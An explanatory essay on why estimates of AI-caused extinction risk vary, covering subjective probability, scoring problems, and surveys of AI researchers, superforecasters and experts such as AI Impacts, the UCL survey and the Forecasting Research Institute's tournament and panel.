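# Estimates of extinction risk from AI: why they vary and how they bear on policy

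## What it means to put a probability on AI catastrophe

Researchers and polling organisations have asked AI specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparably severe disaster. The answers run from zero to near certainty. Suppose an engineer and an economist, who both follow the field closely, are asked "How likely is AI to wipe us out?" The engineer says 0.1% and the economist says 20%, which is two hundred times as high. They may disagree deeply about the technology, or they may have answered different questions and would accept each other's figures once they had spelled those questions out.

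### Degrees of belief

The engineer and the economist are each reporting a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0% (certain it will not happen) to 100% (certain it will). Neither figure is a frequency. An insurer who puts the chance of a fire in a given house at one in 500 a year has counted fires in many thousands of houses, but nobody can count the civilisations that built advanced AI and see what share died out.

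The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in *Truth and probability* (1931) that the odds at which a person will accept a bet measure how strongly that person believes in the outcome. Someone who would pay at most 20 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow believes in rain to degree 20%. Ramsey also set out axioms of rational choice that imply the ordinary laws of probability, so anyone who gives 10% to extinction by 2100 cannot consistently give 15% to extinction by 2050. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, philosophers and cognitive scientists still model opinion this way and treat learning as the revision of degrees of belief. No one could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction, but a person can instead estimate their degree of belief by comparison, for instance by considering whether extinction by 2100 seems more or less likely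 than drawing the one red ball from a bag of five.

People put numbers on the risk of AI catastrophe because words are too vague. "A serious risk" can mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another, and neither will notice. But the numbers imply more precision than anyone has. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that there is no standard method for estimating the risk. Each person judges how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and how well governments will cope. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call estimating the probability "a daunting task" and decline to make their own prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling",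 as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

Even a gut feeling can carry some information. In the comments under Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), one reader complained that an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten gives a listener no information, because it covers everything from negligible to very likely. Another replied that the factor of ten should apply to the odds rather than the probability. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying or dividing those odds by ten gives a range from about 1% to about 50%. That range is wide, but someone who holds it still disagrees with someone who estimates one in a million.

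### Why no one can score the forecast

For most forecasts, we can find out whose gut feelings deserve trust. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30% chance of rain. Researchers often grade forecasters with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

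This procedure fails for extinction. Suppose the engineer and the economist both meant extinction by 2100. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, a historian in 2100 can calculate a squared error of 0.000001 for the engineer and 0.04 for the economist, but the economist also expected survival, with 80% confidence. After more than seventy years, a person who had trusted the two equally at the start should therefore favour the engineer by only about 56 to 44.

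A forecaster's good record on other questions is limited evidence of skill at estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, because the Brier score barely reflects skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with 100 questions, half about coin tosses and half about events that happen 5% of the time. Predicting every rare event perfectly, while doing no better than chance on the coin tosses, improves the overall score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. For events that happen once in a thousand times, perfect foresight improves the score on those questions by only about 0.001, a tenth of what a forecaster gains by telling 40% events from 60% events. An excellent record can therefore provide almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

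Forecasts about 2050 cannot be checked against events for decades, so forecasting researchers have looked for a faster way to score them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which randomly splits highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams learn within days how well they did. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity, used a related method and asked participants to predict one another's forecasts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Scoring people this way rewards them for understanding views they do not share, but it does not test whether those views are true. Karger and colleagues concede that teams may converge on a shared misconception.

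### The four parts of a complete estimate

Anyone who gives a forecast that no one can score should at least make clear what outcome it covers, over what time span, under what assumed conditions, and whether the figure allows for preventive action.

The choice of outcome causes the most confusion. Extinction means the death of all, or nearly all, human beings, and surveys set the cut-off differently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the strictest definition, under which a population that can no longer reproduce is not extinct until its last member has disappeared. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but lastingly loses control over its future. It need not involve a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, live comfortably, and find that they no longer have any realistic way to take the decisions back.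 Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. A global catastrophe is a very large disaster short of extinction, such as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected rather than killed, which is a much lower bar.

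Evidence for one of these outcomes does not carry over to another. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction, unlike one for severe disruption, has to explain why no group survives anywhere, even though people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* adds that extinction and disempowerment plausibly need different interventions, and that a person's starting probabilities for the two should be quite different. People who say only "doom" leave out these distinctions. A commenter on King's essay imagined one person giving a probability of 90%, meaning disempowerment, and another replying with 5%, meaning extinction. The two wrongly conclude that they disagree about disempowerment, which both think is very likely.

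King notes that the same phrase can mean death within 5 to 10 years or death within 80 to 200 years, and that at least one well-known podcast host seems to mean "ever". A longer window can only raise the probability. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade, nearly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

Many estimates are also conditional, meaning that they give the probability of an outcome if something else happens, such as developers building AI more capable than any human. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of invented figures. It branches first on whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and then on whether world economic growth passes 15% a year by 2045. The probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the branch. Weighting each branch's figure by the chance of reaching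 that branch gives an overall probability below 8%. Two people could therefore quote 20% and the overall figure from the same tree.

When people give a probability of AI catastrophe, the assumption they most easily leave unstated is how much will be done to prevent it. One person may say 20% assuming that the world carries on as it is, while another says 20% after allowing for the laws and safety research they expect. Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters for the risk if a given policy took effect at once and the risk without it, and treat the difference as the value of the policy. Because the policy is assumed to take effect at once, forecasters don't have to guess whether a parliament would pass it. A low estimate that assumes strict regulation is no reason to do without that regulation.

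The economist's 20% can illustrate the combined effect of the four omissions. Suppose it means the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work and nobody adds to today's precautions. The economist sees a 50% chance that such AI will arrive by then, and no risk without it. The economist also thinks new precautions will probably come and halve the risk. One fifth of the remaining risk is of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a tenth of that extinction risk falls before 2040.

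| Outcome | By | Assumes such AI arrives | Allows for new precautions | Economist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | Yes | No | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | No | No | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | No | Yes | 5% |
| Extinction | 2100 | No | Yes | 1% |
| Extinction | 2040 | No | Yes | 0.1% |

The bottom row matches the engineer's answer, though the economist's beliefs are the same in every row. Apparent agreement can also be misleading. If the engineer had said 5% and meant extinction by 2040, the economist might have agreed, thinking of the third row, without realizing that their estimates of that risk differed by a factor of 50.

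### From a poll to a catchphrase

Researchers first collected opinions on this question in words. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial". In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts for percentages. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the respondents on average gave a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome about one chance in three. Such numbers already had a shorthand, "p(doom)", with p for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler wrote it in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with reasoning and AI risk, and this may have been its first use. The term stayed mostly among that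 forum's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public. King soon urged people to drop the term because it was confusing and had become a sign of belonging to a group. It spread anyway, and in September 2026 Scribner explained it to general readers of the news site Axios, warning that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

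The Müller and Bostrom poll specified only some of the four parts. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, which the questionnaire defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then divided 100 percentage points among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run". The condition is therefore explicit, but the time span is open and the question contains nothing about precautions. The one-in-three figure for the outcome combines the 18% that respondents gave to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" with the 13% they gave to "on balance bad", which could describe a future that is merely disappointing.

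Those percentages are means, and a few high answers can raise a mean far above the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked by size. In the same poll, Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and some picked very late ones.

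The results also depended on who replied. The questionnaire went to 549 people, and 170 answered. Respondents recruited through conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to establish whether nonrespondents thought differently. They wrote that their aim was to gauge perceptions and that readers should take the results "with some grains of salt". The gap between their 31% and the 5% median from later surveys of AI researchers does not show that experts have become less worried, because the two figures differ in the outcome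 they describe, the condition attached and the kind of average used.

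## What surveys of AI researchers have found

The 5% median comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts sends to people who publish AI research. Katja Grace has led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round appears to be the latest with published figures. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016.

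### The people and the questions

In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take part. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17% of the people contacted. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 authors and paid respondents $50 each. That survey had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%, and was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Widening the pool seems to have changed the results little, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the whole sample.

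To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to only a random share of respondents. It also randomly assigned different versions of some questions to test how much the wording mattered. Only 655 people answered one question about extinction, for example, because nearly all of the two thousand others received another version. Some readers have mistaken such low counts for refusals to answer. Because the versions were assigned at random, each group is a fair sample of everyone who took part.

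Four questions dealt with catastrophe, and each person who finished the survey received two of them. Everyone received a question about long-run impact. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. This definition is much more demanding than the one Müller and Bostrom used for the same phrase. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five kinds of effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

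Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, with no time limit. A quarter estimated the probability that it would result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter estimated the probability that AI advances would cause it "within the next 100 years".

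| Question | Answers in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control: the same outcome, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100 years: the same outcome, from any AI advance, within a century | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run impact: "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

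Of the four questions, only the 100-year one sets a deadline, and only the long-run one has respondents assume that a particular kind of AI will exist. None specifies how much prevention effort respondents should assume.

### What the researchers answered

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or less. It does not mean that 5% of AI researchers, or the typical researcher, expect humanity to die out. On the general question the mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because some respondents gave very high answers.

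Many respondents who assigned a real chance to catastrophe were optimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A respondent could consistently give 60% to good outcomes, 30% to neutral or mildly bad ones and 10% to extinction. Sorting researchers into "doomers" and optimists, as some newspapers do, obscures such views.

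Of the four questions, only the long-run one has been asked since 2016. The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three published rounds, while the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, so researchers came to expect very powerful AI sooner even as they became, on average, slightly less inclined to predict disaster from it.

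The steady 5% is less reliable than it looks. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, much the same long-run question. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, a somewhat higher response rate than in 2022 or 2023, and that the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Because the figure went from 5% to 2% and back to 5% within six years, we can conclude little more than that the middle of the field lies at a few per cent.

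Surveys with other kinds of question have also found a large minority who take the possibility of disaster seriously. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. Such a catastrophe could fall short of extinction, and respondents could consider it plausible without assigning it any particular probability.

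The respondents' views on policy were milder than a 5% chance of extinction might suggest. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give higher priority to AI safety research (work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI), up from 49% in 2016. But when asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% chose the current speed and 39% a faster one.

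### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

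This is a fair criticism of the long-run question, since a researcher who doubts that such machines will ever exist may think the overall risk is far lower than the conditional estimate they have to give. But the other three questions don't contain this assumption, and anyone who finds the idea far-fetched can answer 0%. If the assumption were inflating the results, the long-run question should have produced the highest answers, but it produced the smallest share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

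Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complains that the questions invite speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Other critics note that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money goes on paying respondents to reduce bias. Neither point rules out an unconscious influence on which questions the team chose to ask, but the wording is public and readers can judge it for themselves.

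Dietterich's other objection is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis" before giving a number, and they did not have to justify it. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts defends a narrower use of the results. Even if every individual estimate is poor, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. This contradicts the common claim that none of them do, which would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true.

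### Who did not reply

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part. If researchers who worry about AI catastrophe were more likely to respond than those who find the idea silly, the results would overstate the field's concern. This distortion is called non-response bias. It can arise when people decide whether to open the survey, when they see the first questions, or when they drop out partway through. The evidence is better for some of these stages than for others.

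There is strong evidence that dropout did not skew the 2023 median much. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey, and people rarely skipped a question they saw. Grace considers a worst case in which the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were all the least worried people in the sample. Including them would put the true median at roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished.

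Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before having to answer, and extinction was mentioned only on the third. Some may have left because of that mention, but too few to change the result much.

Most people who never opened the survey had little reason to guess that it would ask about risk, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some might have recognised Grace's name or the organisation's. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Any differences in response rates looked like noise, although Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

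A more direct test uses how interested respondents said they were in the subject. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Grace then looked only at people who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so respondents who were already strongly worried about AI cannot account for the result.

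The test is incomplete because it includes only people who chose to take part. Some researchers who have thought very little about AI risk may have skipped the survey because they are impatient with speculation about the future. Even a modest difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents could move the median. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. With a response rate of 15%, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have answered that high, so a gap of less than ten percentage points between the two groups would be enough. The median might then be 2% or 3%, close to what Zhang and colleagues found. The gap would have to be far larger to show that nearly all AI researchers dismiss the risk.

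The measurable differences between people who responded and those who did not do not all bias the result in the same direction. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their under-representation lowers the result. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers, and suspects that busy senior people are under-represented. That may be true, but seniority made little difference to the answers. Mitchell also objects that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adjusting the existing answers cannot correct for that,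 because researchers who published only at those conferences were never eligible for the survey.

In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had declined, and twelve out of tens of thousands answered. Two of the twelve said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Like Müller and Bostrom's three late replies, these answers are too few to estimate anything from.

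### What the survey's authors concede

AI Impacts lists non-response among the survey's remaining weaknesses. Another weakness is that the question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", because the team wanted to capture every scenario that amounts to the end of humanity's prospects. As a result, nobody can say how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers seem in conversation to worry more about those. When the team released the 2023 results in January 2024, headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the 5% also covered futures in which everyone survives.

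Grace and colleagues also concede that the answers are inconsistent. Half of the evidence comes from questions about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart.

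Answers to the extinction questions show a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome cannot be more likely through loss of control than through all causes combined. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. But they were assigned at random, and the most likely explanation is that describing a specific way for things to go wrong made disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages, but Grace and colleagues doubt that researchers with mathematical training would be as easily swayed.

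### A probability and a priority

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which reports a University College London (UCL) survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for hiding their uncertainty behind probabilities. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%).

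The two teams recruited their respondents differently:

| | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online since 2020, chosen at random |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Responses used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| As a share of those invited | 15% | 4.3% |
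| Form of the main risk question | Probability of a stated outcome | Greatest worry, in the respondent's own words |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, including many who did not finish and people the team excluded because they had not ticked the consent box. AI Impacts points out that the UCL paper describes no attempt to measure non-response bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer. Grace's team did more to get a representative sample of its chosen group. The UCL team partly meets Mitchell's objection by choosing a broader group, which includes social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. Both surveys are now old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL survey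 predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Grace's 2023 round predates them too.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the replies. Researchers read them by hand and used 51 categories, which made it hard for any one category to grow large. "Existential risk" is separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), which covers worries about whether AI systems will do what people want, and from "disempowerment" (1.0%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Even so, the three categories together cover at most 8.4% of respondents, close to the figure for misinformation, and some of the replies under alignment and disempowerment concern everyday failures.

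But most of the apparent conflict arises because the teams asked different questions. Grace's team asked how likely an outcome is, and the UCL team asked what worried researchers most. A researcher can give a 5% chance to extinction at some point in the future and still be more worried about fake videos that are already circulating. The UCL team did not ask how large the risk of extinction is, so their result does not mean that 97% of researchers think it is negligible.

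Grace's own data show the same pattern. In 2023 the team asked about half of its respondents how much concern eleven possible harms deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Most (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

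In the UCL team's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the questionnaire left undefined, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. This supports Dietterich's point that the field is divided over the assumption behind the long-run question. Respondents who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who did not).

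The UCL figure is still a reason not to read too much into the 5%. Someone firmly convinced that AI had a 5% chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone might well rank that above misuse or misinformation, but very few researchers did. Some may have expected the disaster to be centuries away, or thought nothing useful could be done about it yet. Others probably gave the number without much confidence, because they could not rule the outcome out.

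## How specialists, superforecasters and safety researchers differ

Grace surveyed people in a single field. To see how much the answer depends on who is asked, researchers have to ask different groups the same question at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests ways of predicting distant events, did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on particular threats, such as AI or nuclear war. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

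### Same question, different people

The tournament used strict definitions. AI had to kill everyone or reduce the world's population below 5,000 to count as causing extinction, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
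|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their median for 2030 was 200 times as high, although both groups thought extinction by then very unlikely. People usually quote only the figures for 2100, where the ratio between the two groups' estimates was smallest.

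Estimates varied even more within each group than between groups. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Two of the AI experts gave far lower estimates than the others, whose answers were spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty. Being an AI expert is therefore only a weak predictor of a person's estimate, and a different group of 29 experts would probably have produced a figure other than 3%.

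Some of the gap between the groups came from different expectations about how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high under this assumption. It was three times as high under a different assumption, that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2070.

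Even that narrowing may be partly due to wording, because the follow-up question asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% in the main tournament. Either way, a large part of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do once it existed.

The groups differed much less about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on such threats. They put nuclear war first and AI second. They may have thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but AI was underfunded at the time.

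### Four months of argument

The tournament gave participants unusually good reasons to change their minds. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone, then joined teams in which experts and superforecasters debated, wrote up their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and accurate short-range forecasts. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that this was still very different from a betting market. The organisers mostly relied on people with good records to give their honest opinions.

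Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. This is odd if participants were weighing each new argument as evidence, because two people who share all their evidence should usually end up closer together. Karger and colleagues think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong.

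They cite two findings in support. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Both findings count against the worried participants in particular, but neither shows that the superforecasters were more open to persuasion, since the superforecasters did not change their forecasts either.

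In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' forecasts, tended to be less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. This also seems to favour the lower estimates, but the median for the top experts comes from only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

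Accuracy on short-range questions also gives little reason to favor one group over another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### What the 2026 panel found

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best source of newer figures is a panel the institute has since set up. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel runs monthly surveys of experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using much the same definition as the tournament.

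The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without assuming either scenario.

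| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the figures for the rapid scenario as roughly five times those for the slow one. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow so large, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

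In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because panellists who imagined very rapid progress may also have imagined weak regulation or an international race.

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The panel's experts gave lower medians of 2% and 5%, but these don't show that any particular expert has become less worried. The two groups are largely different kinds of people, since the tournament's figures came from 30 specialists in AI, while the panel's experts also include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The panel was also forecasting over a shorter period, with less than five years left until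 2030, compared with eight for the tournament. The panel's 5% is a figure for catastrophe and should not be compared with the tournament's 3% for extinction.

The evidence is clearer that experts and superforecasters now agree about AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters were sceptical that AGI would arrive by 2050. In the panel's Wave 8, in April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts of how AI will rank among history's technologies by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it will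 matter about as much as electricity and a 35% chance that it will matter more. Superforecasters gave 34% and about 32%.

Among people surveyed in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's importance, on a scale from one to ten, rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts' did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier wave of the survey, in which the experts expected more progress wherever the two groups differed. By Wave 8, though, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

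Superforecasters were also more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. In Wave 9, respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often pictured a cyberattack, or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Unless superforecasters have changed their minds completely since 2022, their low estimates of extinction risk that year did not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

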